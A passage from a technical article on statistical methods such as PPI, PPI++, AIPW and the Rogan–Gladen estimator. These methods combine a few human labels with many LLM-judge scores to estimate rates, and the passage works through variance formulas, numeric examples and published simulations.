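λ* = Cov(Y, S) / ((1 + n/N) Var(S)).

Substituting λ* back removes Cov(Y, S)²/(n(1 + n/N)Var(S)) from the variance of the labelled mean. Since 1/(1 + n/N) = N/M = 1 − π, and r² = Cov(Y, S)²/(Var(Y)Var(S)), the result is

Var(θ̂(λ*)) = (Var(Y)/n) (1 − (1 − π) r²).

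In large samples, the tuned estimator is therefore never worse than the labels alone. Its improvement depends on the score only through r², the squared correlation between the score and the outcome. A score with the wrong sign, the wrong scale or a constant error therefore works as well as it would with those errors corrected. With unlimited unlabelled items, the variance falls by the fraction r².

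The analyst doesn't know Cov(Y, S) or Var(S), so PPI++ estimates the covariance from the labelled items and the variance from all items. Estimating λ doesn't change the asymptotic variance, because λ multiplies a difference between two averages that shrinks to zero, but the estimation error in λ can matter when there are few labels.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the tuning with outcomes from a standard normal distribution. They created each prediction by adding noise with standard deviation 0.1, 1 or 2 to the true outcome. Their results follow from the variance formulas. With many unlabelled items, untuned PPI has 0.01, 1 and 4 times the variance of the labels-only estimate at these three noise levels, while tuned PPI has 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8 times.

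The judge's grades for the 10,000 chatbot answers have a variance of 0.2244 and a covariance of 0.144 with the human grades, so r² is 0.385. With 500 human grades, λ* is 0.61.

| Estimator | M × variance | Standard error, in points | Equivalent number of human grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 4.80 | 2.19 | 500 |
| PPI | 3.76 | 1.94 | 638 |
| AIPW with the verdict as it is | 3.59 | 1.90 | 668 |
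| PPI++ with λ* | 3.04 | 1.74 | 788 |

The same verdicts are equivalent to 288 extra human grades with the best coefficient and 138 with plain PPI. The verdict has to be shrunk because its two values differ by 1, while the corresponding shares of acceptable answers, 82% and 18%, differ by only 0.64.

According to Gronsbell and colleagues, three groups of researchers noticed at about the same time that PPI can be less precise than using the labels alone, and all three proposed weights. The methods differ when there are several parameters to estimate, such as the coefficients of a regression. PPI++ uses one weight for all of them, PSPA (post-prediction adaptive inference), by Miao and colleagues, gives each parameter its own weight, and PDC uses a full matrix of weights. A mean is a single parameter and needs only one weight, so the three methods have the same optimum.

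### When a straight line is enough

Multiplying the score S by a coefficient b is equivalent to using the linear correction a + bS, because the constant a cancels when the number of labels is fixed. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes PPI and PPI++ as approximations to E[Y | S], the best prediction of Y from the score. PPI approximates it by S itself, and PPI++ by a multiple of S.

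The excess-variance formula shows when this approximation costs nothing. If an estimator uses the prediction function a + bS, its variance exceeds the score-only bound by

((1 − π)/π) Var(E[Y | S] − a − bS).

This variance is zero exactly when E[Y | S] − bS is constant, which means that E[Y | S] is a straight line with slope b at all the values the score takes. So under random labelling, the best linear correction reaches the score-only bound exactly when E[Y | S] is a straight line in S. The same argument with μ(X) in place of E[Y | S] shows that it reaches the full-feature bound exactly when μ(X) is a straight line in S.

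If the relation is curved, the best b is still the regression slope, Cov(Y, S)/Var(S), because E[Y | S] has the same covariance with S as Y does. The remaining variance is then

Var(E[Y | S]) − Cov(Y, S)²/Var(S) = η² Var(Y) − r² Var(Y).

The first term on the right uses the definition of η², the share of the outcome's variance that the best function of S explains. Multiplying by (1 − π)/π gives the shortfall of the best linear correction:

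(η² − r²) Var(Y) (1 − π)/π.

Suppose the judge rates each chatbot answer 0, 1 or 2, and uses each rating for a third of the answers. People would accept 10% of the answers rated 0, 80% of those rated 1 and 90% of those rated 2, so most of the increase is between 0 and 1. The best-fitting straight line predicts 20%, 60% and 100%, so it's wrong by 10, 20 and 10 percentage points. Its mean squared error relative to the true shares is 0.02.

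In this example, η² is 0.528 and r² is 0.444. With 500 human grades among 10,000 answers, the linear correction has a variance of 2.77, and the score-only bound is 2.39. The difference of 0.38 is 19 times 0.02. With the best line, the 500 grades give the same precision as 865 grades used alone. With the three true shares, they would give the same precision as 1,003.

Linear correction can gain nothing from a very informative score. For example, if a score measures an answer's length, and people reject very short and very long answers equally often, r² can be zero while η² is large.

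A straight line is always enough for a yes-or-no score, since it can pass through any two points. It's also enough if the score and the outcome are jointly normal, as in the PPI++ simulation. In other cases there is little reason to expect an exactly straight relation, but a nearly straight one loses little efficiency.

When unlabelled items are plentiful, the general limit on how far a score can reduce the variance is 1 − η². This equals 1 − r² only when the average label is a linear function of the score. For the three ratings above, 1 − r² is 0.56 and the limit is 0.47. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) describes 1 − r² as the efficiency bound, but notes a paragraph later that a nonlinear function of the predictions may do better.

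*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) makes the opposite error. It proves that a tuned estimator reaches the full-feature bound if the model's prediction equals μ, and concludes from how rarely this holds that PPI generally falls short. For the mean, this condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. A model whose score is always 0.4 + 0.2μ makes large errors, but the fitted coefficient corrects them completely. The PPI++ paper has a less strict condition, which allows the prediction's deviation from θ to be a fixed non-negative multiple of μ − θ. This condition still excludes scores with a constant error and scores that fall as μ rises, although neither problem affects the tuned estimate of a mean.

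Zou and colleagues' practical conclusion still holds after this correction, because few models have a score that is an exact straight-line function of μ. Xu and colleagues also find that existing PPI estimators do not reach the bound unless strong assumptions about the model hold. Zou and colleagues still recommend PPI in some situations, because PPI with a tuned score may do as well on limited data as an estimator that reaches the bound in theory, and because PPI is easier to compute and explain.

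### PPI as AIPW with a stretched score

PPI and AIPW with the same score differ in one detail. PPI averages the scores of the unlabelled items, and AIPW averages the scores of all items, including the labelled ones. The average over all items is S̄_M = π S̄_n + (1 − π) S̄_N. Rearranging gives

S̄_N − S̄_n = (S̄_M − S̄_n)/(1 − π).

PPI is therefore the same as Ȳ + (S̄_M − S̄_n)/(1 − π), which is AIPW with the prediction function S/(1 − π). The factor 1/(1 − π) is 1.11 when 10% of items are labelled and 2 when half are. The PPI++ paper gives the same relation in reverse, with AIPW as PPI with the coefficient λ = 1/(1 + n/N), which equals 1 − π.

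Stretching does harm when the score is already right. If S = μ, PPI's prediction function differs from μ by μπ/(1 − π), and the excess-variance formula gives

((1 − π)/π) × (π/(1 − π))² × Var(μ) = Var(μ) π/(1 − π).

PPI does not reach the efficiency bound even with a perfect score, as van der Laan and van der Laan point out. It estimates the average of μ from N items when M are available, and the resulting excess is 0.11 × Var(μ) at π = 0.1 and exactly Var(μ) at π = 0.5.

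In the example with everyday and mathematics questions, Var(μ) is 0.09. With 10% of the answers labelled, the bound is 1.59 and PPI's variance is 1.60. With half of them labelled, the bound is 0.39, but PPI's variance is 0.48, the same as the labelled mean's, so PPI gains nothing from even a perfect model. This happens in any population when n = N, because PPI's variance is then Var(μ)/n + E[Var(Y | X)]/n = Var(Y)/n. If more than half of the items have labels, PPI with a perfect model has a higher variance than the labelled mean.

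Some papers nevertheless call PPI efficient when the score equals the conditional mean. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, prove that it reaches the bound in that case, but their proof is for an estimator that averages the predictions over the whole population, including the labelled items. That estimator is AIPW, and the result is correct for it. For the original PPI estimator, the result is approximately right when labels are a small part of the data. The variance exceeds the bound by at most a fraction π/(1 − π) of the bound, or about 5% with 500 labels among 10,000 items, and by much less if the features leave a good deal of the outcome unexplained. In the galaxy application, the labelled share was too small for the difference to matter in practice.

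If the score is wrong, stretching it can help or hurt. A cautious judge that scores all everyday answers 0.65 and all mathematical answers 0.55 understates the difference between the groups, so stretching moves its scores slightly in the right direction. An overconfident judge's scores need shrinking instead. Once the coefficient λ is fitted, averaging over N or M items makes no difference, because the best λ adjusts by exactly the factor 1 − π.

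### Fitting the coefficient by least squares

The best prediction function of the form a + bS is the ordinary regression line of Y on S. This suggests a simple procedure, which van der Laan and van der Laan call linear calibration. The analyst regresses the outcome on the score among the labelled items, applies the fitted line to every item and averages the results. The residuals of a least-squares fit with a constant average zero, so the AIPW correction term vanishes and the average of the fitted values is already the AIPW estimate:

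Ȳ + b̂ (S̄_M − S̄_n).

PPI++ has the same form with a slightly different slope. Both methods divide the covariance among the labelled items by an estimate of Var(S). PPI++ computes that estimate from all M items, while least squares uses only the n labelled ones. The two estimates of the mean differ by the difference between the slopes times the difference between two average scores. Each factor shrinks to zero as the samples grow, and their product shrinks faster than the standard error. The methods therefore have the same asymptotic variance, although their estimates usually differ a little on real data.

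This equivalence requires that the coefficient λ can take any value. The PPI++ paper explicitly allows this for the mean. For models such as logistic regression, it guarantees that the fitting problem is convex, and hence easy to solve, only if λ is between 0 and 1. One remedy it offers is to replace estimates of λ below 0 with 0 and those above 1 with 1. According to van der Laan and van der Laan, the official software package, ppi_py, applies this restriction, which can make the estimate of a mean less precise.

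The two groups of questions, again with 10% of the answers labelled, show how much the restriction can increase the variance. Each judge below gives one score to everyday answers and another to mathematical ones. The entries are M times the variance, for which the bound is 1.59.

| Judge's scores, everyday / mathematics | PPI | AIPW, score as it is | PPI++, λ from 0 to 1 | PPI++, any λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
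| 0.9 / 0.3 (correct) | 1.60 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 1 / 0 (overconfident) | 2.18 | 1.95 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 0.65 / 0.55 (cautious) | 2.13 | 2.15 | 2.13 | 1.59 |
| 0.3 / 0.9 (reversed) | 5.20 | 4.83 | 2.40 | 1.59 |

With the reversed judge, the best λ is −0.9. The restricted version sets λ to zero, which discards the predictions and gives the same variance as using only the labels. A reversed score can come from a bad model, but it also arises when a judge reports the probability that an answer is wrong and the analyst wants the share that is right. An analyst who notices the reversal can flip the score.

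The upper limit is harder to notice. The best coefficient for the cautious judge is 5.4, so limiting it to 1 loses about two thirds of the possible gain. Language models that compress their scores into a narrow range would cause the same problem.

### How much of this was new

Survey statisticians had known most of these formulas for decades, including the difference estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, finds that the PPI estimate of a mean is this same estimator. PPI++ likewise corresponds to the generalised regression estimator in the textbook by Särndal and colleagues, with λ acting as the regression coefficient.

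The match is exact if the prediction average includes the labelled items, as it does in survey sampling. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) gives the 1976 estimator with the predictions summed over the entire population. The best coefficient is then Cov(Y, S)/Var(S), as in Mozer's article. The factor 1 + n/N appears in PPI++ only because its prediction average excludes the labelled items.

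Other fields had found the same correction. Chen and Chen (2000) studied regressions in which every participant has a cheap measurement and a few also have an accurate one. They fitted the same regression to the cheap measurement twice, once on the few participants and once on everyone, and used the difference to adjust the estimate from the accurate data. Gronsbell and colleagues apply this estimator to predictions. For a mean it becomes Ȳ − b̂(S̄_n − S̄_M), which is the linear calibration estimator. They also note that the formula appears in work on computer simulation, where an analyst estimating the power of a new statistical test can improve the estimate by running an old test, whose power is known, on the same simulated data.

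Empirical efficiency maximisation (Rubin and van der Laan, 2008) is a predecessor of the tuning step. It selects a prediction function from a chosen class by minimising the estimated variance of the final estimator. According to van der Laan and van der Laan, PPI++ is the special case in which the class contains only multiples of one score.

Mozer writes that the PPI literature does not fully acknowledge its survey roots. This criticism is less fair to the first paper than to some later ones, since Angelopoulos and colleagues stated in 2023 that their estimator of the mean is the difference estimator and cited AIPW as a similar way to remove bias. They claimed novelty for other features of their method. It covers medians and other quantiles, regression coefficients and other quantities that minimise an average convex loss. It provides intervals that are valid at a fixed sample size as well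 as large-sample ones, and it handles some differences between the labelled and unlabelled populations. It also treats the model as a black box trained elsewhere, whereas survey statisticians typically fit a model to the same sample they use for the estimate.

The PPI++ paper adds faster computation. For a logistic regression, the original method had to test every candidate value on a grid, which is impractical with more than two or three coefficients. PPI++ computes a point estimate and puts an interval around it. However, the paper is too dismissive of older survey techniques, describing them as "limited to simple estimands" and saying that they do not use machine learning. The official-statistics paper lists survey estimators from 2019, four years before PPI++, that are built on regression trees.

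For a population mean, then, neither the estimator nor its optimal coefficient was new in 2023. PPI did add a wider range of targets and accessible software, and Mozer credits both. The older literature also has advice that PPI users can miss, for example about what they are estimating. A company may only want to know the share of acceptable answers among the 10,000 on file, not the chatbot's long-run rate. The average prediction over those answers is then a known number, and the term Var(Y)/M drops out of the variance. This lowers the standard error of the tuned estimate from 1.74 to 1.67 points.

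Using a single correction can also bias comparisons. Suppose a judge overrates one chatbot by six points and a second by one point. If the analyst pools the human grades and applies one correction to both chatbots, subtracting one estimate from the other cancels the correction. The first chatbot's advantage is still overstated by five points, and collecting more human grades doesn't reduce the error. Mozer recommends computing a separate correction for each group, which is standard practice in survey sampling.

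## Yes-or-no verdicts from a language-model judge

In many evaluations, a judge gives only a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether an answer is correct or whether the first of two answers is better. Chen and colleagues analyse this case, in which the verdict S and the human label Y are both 0 or 1 and people label a random sample. Because S takes only two values, E[Y | S] is a linear function of S. The tuned linear correction therefore always reaches the score-only bound, even if the judge is poor or makes one kind of mistake far more often than the other.

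Two rates describe the judge. Its sensitivity, q₁ = P(S = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of positive items that get a positive verdict. Its specificity, q₀ = P(S = 0 | Y = 0), is the share of negative items that get a negative one. The overall share of positive verdicts is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀),

and Bayes' rule gives the two points on the line:

E[Y | S = 1] = θq₁/p and E[Y | S = 0] = θ(1 − q₁)/(1 − p).

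The slope is the difference between them, which simplifies to

b = θ(1 − θ)(q₁ + q₀ − 1) / (p(1 − p)).

The numerator is Cov(Y, S) and the denominator is Var(S), so b is the ordinary regression slope. The PPI++ coefficient is (1 − π)b. The term q₁ + q₀ − 1 is Youden's index, J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are independent of the human labels.

### A worked example

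Suppose the company wants to know how many of 2,000 chatbot answers contain a factual error. People check a random 200, and a language-model judge checks all 2,000. In truth, 20% of the answers contain an error. The judge flags 80% of those and passes 90% of the rest.

Out of every 100 answers, the judge flags 24, of which 16 contain an error and 8 do not, and it misses 4 that contain an error. The fraction of answers with an error is 16/24 = 0.667 among those flagged and 4/76 = 0.053 among the rest. The slope is 0.614, the PPI++ coefficient is 0.9 × 0.614 = 0.553, and r² is 0.430.

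| Estimator | M × variance | Standard error | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 1.60 | 0.0283 | 200 |
| PPI | 1.39 | 0.0263 | 231 |
| Tuned correction (PPI++) | 0.98 | 0.0221 | 326 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.54 | 0.0356 | 126 |

The third row matches the bound. The variance of E[Y | S] is 0.0688, which leaves 0.0912 unexplained, so the bound is 0.0688 + 0.0912/0.1 = 0.98. The estimator in the last row, which many evaluators would think of first, does worse than ignoring the judge.

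### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed this estimator in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the equation for p above to find θ:

θ̂(RG) = (p̂ + q̂₀ − 1) / (q̂₀ + q̂₁ − 1).

Here p̂ is the share of positive verdicts among the unlabelled items, and the two error rates are estimated from the labelled ones. Lee and colleagues recommend this estimator for language-model judges.

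Chen and colleagues give its large-sample variance:

(1/J²) [ p(1 − p)/N + (θq₁(1 − q₁) + (1 − θ)q₀(1 − q₀))/n ].

Dividing by J multiplies the random error in the estimator's numerator by 1/J, so it multiplies the variance by 1/J². In the example, the bracket is 0.00062, which is smaller than the variance of the human average, 0.00080. But J is 0.7, and dividing by J² = 0.49 raises the variance to 0.00127. If J were 0.2, the division would multiply the bracket by 25.

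An identity from Fiedler makes the comparison with PPI++ easier. When the same labelled items supply both error rates, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is exactly

Ȳ + (1/Ĵ)(S̄_N − S̄_n).

This is the PPI++ formula with the coefficient 1/J. In the example, 1/J is 1.43, but the best coefficient is 0.553. The gap comes from running a regression in the wrong direction. J is the slope of the verdict on the outcome, because the chance of a flag rises by 0.7 when an answer contains an error. The slope of the outcome on the verdict is b = r²/J, where r is their correlation, so it equals 1/J only when the two are perfectly correlated. The Rogan–Gladen coefficient is therefore larger than b by a factor of 1/r², which is 2.3 here.

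Suppose the judge flags 52 of the 200 labelled answers (26%) and 432 of the other 1,800 (24%). People find errors in 35 of the 52 flagged answers and 8 of the remaining 148, a total of 43, or 21.5% of the labelled sample. Flagged answers are wrong more often, and the labelled sample contains slightly too many of them, so an estimate of the overall error rate should be somewhat below 21.5%.

| Estimator | Adjustment, in points | Estimate |
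|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 21.5% |
| Tuned correction | −1.1 | 20.4% |
| PPI | −2.0 | 19.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen | −2.8 | 18.7% |

Rogan–Gladen treats the whole two-point difference in flags as a difference in real errors, then enlarges it to make up for the errors the judge misses. But a sample can also have extra flags because it happens to contain more false positives, which the fitted slope of 0.62 takes into account.

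### Maximum likelihood and the ordering of the estimators

Maximum likelihood also estimates θ, q₁ and q₀, by choosing the values that make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable. Chen and colleagues prove, by inverting the Fisher information matrix, that this estimator has the same asymptotic variance as the tuned correction, so modelling the judge's error rates does not in itself cause the weakness.

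There is a simpler way to see this. The probability of a labelled item's data is P(S) × P(Y | S), and that of an unlabelled item is just P(S). The likelihood therefore splits into two parts. All 2,000 verdicts determine the estimate of p, and the 200 human labels determine the shares of errors among flagged and unflagged answers. In the sample above, these are 484/2,000, 35/52 and 8/148, and the estimate is

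0.242 × 0.673 + 0.758 × 0.054 = 20.4%.

This is the estimate from the least-squares version of the tuned correction. The three parameters can describe any joint distribution of two yes-or-no variables, so the likelihood assumes nothing beyond what the semiparametric analysis assumes, and the two bounds must be equal.

Chen and colleagues arrive at this ordering for any judge that does better than chance:

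efficient estimator = maximum likelihood = PPI++ with the best coefficient, then PPI, then Rogan–Gladen.

The order follows from the coefficients, because the variance is a quadratic function of the coefficient and rises as the coefficient moves away from its best value in either direction. The slope b is a difference between two probabilities and cannot exceed 1, so the best coefficient, (1 − π)b, is always below 1. PPI uses a coefficient of 1, so it always overcorrects a yes-or-no judge. Rogan–Gladen uses 1/J, which is at least 1, so it overcorrects more than PPI unless the judge is perfect.

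Labels alone correspond to a coefficient of zero and have no fixed place in this ordering. They are never better than the tuned correction in large samples, but they often beat the other two. Rewriting the variance formula in terms of r² shows that Rogan–Gladen improves on the labels only if

r² > (1 + n/N)/2.

With unlimited unlabelled items the threshold is one half, the point at which the tuned correction would already double the effective number of labels.

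Lee and colleagues derived an equivalent condition in terms of sensitivity, specificity and the true rate. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, using comparisons that involved the model Alpaca-13B. No judge met the condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. They concluded that human labels alone still give the lower variance on Chatbot Arena. This is correct for the Rogan–Gladen estimator but understates how useful the judges are, because the tuned correction can reduce variance using any verdict that correlates with the human labels.

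### Simulations and a test on Chatbot Arena

Chen and colleagues simulated datasets of 2,000 items, with true rates from 10% to 90% and sensitivities and specificities of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. People labelled 1%, 5% or 10% of the items, or about 20, 100 or 200 labels. They repeated each setting 1,000 times and aimed for intervals that contain the true rate 90% of the time.

When sensitivity equalled specificity, intervals based on the judge's uncorrected rate usually missed the true rate, except when the true rate was near 50%, where false positives and false negatives cancel. The corrected methods had coverage close to 90%. PPI++ and the efficient estimator gave nearly identical intervals, typically 35–55% narrower than PPI's. Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++ and the efficient estimator when sensitivity and specificity were 0.6, and they contained the true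 rate more often than intended when there were few labels and the judge was weak.

Rogan–Gladen also had a noticeable bias with 20 labels. If positives are rare, a sample of 20 may contain only about three, and the estimate of sensitivity is then typically off by 0.3. Maximum likelihood gave slightly wider intervals than PPI++, with coverage closer to 90%. Since the underlying estimates agree, this difference must come from how the study computed the intervals or searched for the maximum.

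For a test on real data, Chen and colleagues took human votes from Chatbot Arena for three pairs of models. Claude Opus 4 won 52.3% of the votes against Gemini 2.5 Flash (493 comparisons), 49.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro (414) and 45.1% against Qwen3-235B (494). The judges were GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In each of 1,000 random splits, the researchers used 10% of the human votes and hid the rest.

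| Method | Mean width of the 90% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++, efficient estimator, maximum likelihood | 0.27–0.30 | close to 90% |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 | slightly above 90% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 | 100% |

A Rogan–Gladen interval of this width covers most of the range from 0 to 1, so it gives almost no information about which model people prefer. Intervals around the uncorrected verdicts were narrow, but they never contained the true win rate when GPT-4o-mini judged the Gemini 2.5 Pro pair or when either judge evaluated the Qwen pair.

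The tuned methods were better than other ways of using these judges, but not clearly better than using the human votes alone. A standard 90% interval from 49 human votes has a width of about 0.23, and one from 41 votes about 0.26, slightly less than the widths in the first row. The judges were too weak to help much. Their estimated J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, which implies an r² of at most about 0.22 and a reduction in width of no more than about 10%. These estimates of J are rough because each comes from fewer than 50 votes.

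More capable judges than these two now exist, and the tuned correction would help more if their r² were higher. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that stronger judges are less biased, but still biased. On LLMBar, a benchmark for judges, changing the position of the answers flipped 32% of verdicts from the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 12% to 15% of verdicts from MiniMax's models.

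### When error rates are worth modelling

The comparison so far assumed that the labelled items are a random sample of the population. Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when they are not. Suppose the company launches a second chatbot, has no human labels for it, and wants to reuse the 200 labels from the first. The new chatbot makes errors in 40% of its answers, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. The judge flags 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 38% of the new answers. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.38 − 0.10)/0.7 = 40%, which is correct. PPI gives 34%, and PPI++ with its old coefficient gives 28%.

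Labels are not missing at random in this example, because answers with errors are rarer among the labelled items than among new items with the same verdict. Lee and colleagues show in simulations that Rogan–Gladen stays unbiased under such a shift, while PPI and the labelled average do not. Fiedler proves that an estimator of the PPI++ form can be unbiased here only with the coefficient 1/J. Using labels from a different population therefore means accepting the large variance, but there is no reason to accept it when the labels come from the right population.

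*Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2021) reached a similar conclusion before language-model judges were common. It compared a Rogan–Gladen type of estimator with one that averages estimates of E[Y | S]. The averaging estimator had the smaller mean squared error only when the classifier was weak or the true rate had hardly changed.

This advantage depends on the error rates staying the same, and they often don't. Fiedler had judges assess the reasoning of two models on multiple-choice questions with known answers. In biology, Mistral Large approved 98.8% of the correct responses from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 74.6% of those from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. Rogan–Gladen with Qwen's error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. PPI++, with separate labels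 for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, and its interval started at 5.9 points, so it also excluded the true difference.

Reliable outside knowledge of the error rates can be very valuable. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, study constrained maximum likelihood, which restricts sensitivity and specificity to chosen values or ranges. If the analyst knows both rates exactly, the human labels and the unlabelled verdicts provide two separate estimates of θ, and their precisions add:

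1/Var(θ̂) = n/(θ(1 − θ)) + NJ²/(p(1 − p)).

Knowing the rates lowers the efficiency bound, as does any correct assumption about the population. In the example, the standard error falls from 0.0221 to 0.0128, which is equivalent to increasing the number of human labels from 326 to 974.

If the assumed rates are wrong, the estimate has a bias that more data will not remove. By the formulas of Shen and colleagues, overstating specificity by one point shifts the estimate here by about 0.9 points, because 80% of the answers are sound. Overstating sensitivity by one point shifts it by about 0.2 points. If only one rate is wrong, the assumption lowers the mean squared error in this example as long as the mistake is within about two points for specificity or about eight for sensitivity. With a one-point mistake in specificity and the same labelled share, ordinary maximum likelihood would have a lower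 mean squared error than the constrained version beyond about 7,900 items.

In their experiments, Shen and colleagues computed a 75% credible interval for each error rate from the same human labels, without outside knowledge, and required the estimates to stay inside it. Such intervals contain no new information, so they can't lower the large-sample bound. They can still make an estimate from few labels more stable, and the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and other methods that treat all items alike. The paper's theory covers only fixed error rates, not intervals calculated from the data.

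### Error rates that depend on the item

A judge may be reliable on some kinds of question and poor on others. The tuned correction still reaches the score-only bound, because the proof uses only the joint distribution of Y and S. Sensitivity and specificity can be averages over very different items, since a random labelled sample is drawn from the same mixture of items as the population. But an analyst who also records the kind of question can achieve a variance below the score-only bound.

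Suppose that half of the 2,000 answers concern simple facts, on which the judge is always right. On the other half, it flags only 60% of errors and passes 80% of sound answers. Both halves have a true error rate of 20%, so the judge's overall sensitivity and specificity are still 0.8 and 0.9.

| Kind of question | Share with an error, if flagged | Share with an error, if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
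| Simple facts | 100% | 0% |
| Everything else | 43% | 11% |
| Both together | 67% | 5% |

A correction based only on the verdict has to use the last row, so its standard error is still 0.0221, equivalent to 326 human labels. For an analyst who uses both the verdict and the kind of question, the bound is 0.79 on the M × variance scale, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.0199, or 406 human labels. No function of the verdict alone can reach this bound, because a flagged answer is certainly wrong for one kind of question and probably correct for the other.

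With only two kinds of question, an analyst can reach the lower bound by fitting a separate linear correction for each kind and weighting the two estimates by each kind's share of all the answers. For richer features, Chen and colleagues suggest replacing E[Y | S] with E[Y | X, S] in the efficient influence function. This is the full-feature form from 1994, and the analyst must learn a much more complicated function from the same 200 labels to use it.

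Shen and colleagues used an intermediate approach. They divided items into three equal-sized groups by the judge's stated confidence and estimated error rates separately in each. They combined this with their constraints and collected more human labels in the groups where the verdicts were uncertain. They tested the combined method on SafeRLHF, a collection of answers with human safety labels, using LLaMA-3.3-70B to judge answers written by Alpaca-7B. With few labels, its mean squared error was more than 30% lower than that of the alternatives.

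## Ratings and miscalibrated scores

A straight line is always enough for a yes-or-no verdict, but not always for a rating with three or more values. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2025) analyses a small example in which a judge gives each item a rating S of 1, 2 or 3, each with probability one third. The true outcome Y, which might be an expert's quality score, is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean that depends on the rating. Chen and colleagues reran this design with means of 1, 2 and m, varying m from 3 to 9.

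### Three ratings

In an example with m = 9, experts score 10% of the items. The population mean is 4, although the average rating is 2. The three conditional means differ from 4 by −3, −2 and 5, so Var(E[Y | S]) is 38/3, or 12.67. Adding the noise variance of 1 gives Var(Y) = 13.67, so η² is 12.67/13.67 = 0.927.

For the linear correction, Cov(Y, S) is 8/3 and Var(S) is 2/3. The best slope is therefore 4, and r² is 0.780.

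| Rating | True mean outcome | Best straight line | Error of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | −1 |

The mean squared error of the line is 2, which is (η² − r²)Var(Y), the quantity in the shortfall formula. With 2,000 items and 200 labels, the estimators compare as follows:

| Estimator | Variance relative to labels alone | Standard error | Equivalent number of labels |
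|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 1 | 0.261 | 200 |
| PPI | 0.66 | 0.213 | 301 |
| Best linear correction | 0.30 | 0.143 | 672 |
| Score-only bound | 0.17 | 0.106 | 1,206 |

The linear correction more than triples the effective number of labels, but the same ratings could provide the equivalent of another 534.

If m is 3 instead, the means are 1, 2 and 3 and lie on a line. Both r² and η² are 0.4, and the linear correction reaches the bound. The shortfall grows with m:

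| m | PPI | Best linear correction | Score-only bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.644 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| 5 | 0.505 | 0.383 | 0.331 |
| 7 | 0.587 | 0.315 | 0.214 |
| 9 | 0.664 | 0.298 | 0.166 |

As m increases further, η² approaches 1 but r² approaches only 0.75. The ratings then predict the outcome almost perfectly, but the linear correction never reduces the variance by more than about 70%.

Chen and colleagues simulated 2,000 items 500 times for each value of m, with 5%, 10% or 20% of the items labelled. All the corrected estimators had about the intended 90% coverage. At m = 3, their intervals were nearly the same width. At larger values of m, PPI had the widest intervals, PPI++ and a fitted line had narrower ones, and methods that could follow the bend had the narrowest.

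### Ranking well and having the right values

The ratings order items correctly whether m is 3 or 9, because a higher rating always goes with a higher average outcome. A score is calibrated if E[Y | S] = S, so that items with a score of 2 have an average outcome of 2. The ratings are calibrated when m is 3, but when m is 9, the rating of 3 is badly wrong as a prediction.

Replacing the ratings 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 2 and 9 raises r² from 0.780 to 0.927 without changing the ranking or η². But calibration alone isn't enough, because a judge that gave every item a score of 4 would be perfectly calibrated and useless.

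van der Laan and van der Laan found an extreme case of bad scaling in public evaluations of language models. One task was to estimate how often people preferred each model's answers, using scores from several automatic evaluators. With 100 human labels, PPI had a mean squared error of 0.495, averaged over evaluators and models, while the labels alone had 0.0014. These figures correspond to typical errors of 70 and 4 percentage points. The average hides large differences, since the evaluators Skywork and Athene caused the worst losses and ArmoRM much smaller ones.

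Even badly scaled scores can contain useful information. ArmoRM also scored answers to problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. When van der Laan and van der Laan divided the answers into twelve groups by score, the share of correct answers rose from 7.8% in the lowest group to 92.0% in the highest. But the scores had a mean squared error of 0.468 when read as probabilities, while guessing 50% every time would have given 0.25. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores, reduced the error to 0.202 on the remaining answers after 100 labels were used for fitting. It also has two coefficients, but it keeps the predictions between 0 and 1.

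### A separate mean for each rating

When a score has few values, the simplest nonlinear remedy is to average the labelled outcomes separately for each rating and weight each average by that rating's share of all items. This method worked for everyday and mathematics questions.

For example, suppose the three ratings are equally common among all 2,000 items, but the 200 labelled items include 60 with rating 1, 80 with rating 2 and 60 with rating 3. Suppose also that the mean labels for the three ratings are exactly 1, 2 and 9, respectively. The plain average of the labels is 3.8, which is too low because the sample contains too few items with the highest rating.

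A linear correction compares only the average ratings, which are 2.0 in both groups, so it makes no adjustment and also gives 3.8. Using the three separate means accounts for the whole mix of ratings and gives (1 + 2 + 9)/3 = 4. In large samples, this estimator reaches the score-only bound whatever the three means are.

A continuous score has too many values for this, but the analyst can divide its range into fixed intervals and use a mean for each one. This is called histogram binning. Wider intervals contain more labels but combine items with different average outcomes.

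### Flexible regression on the score

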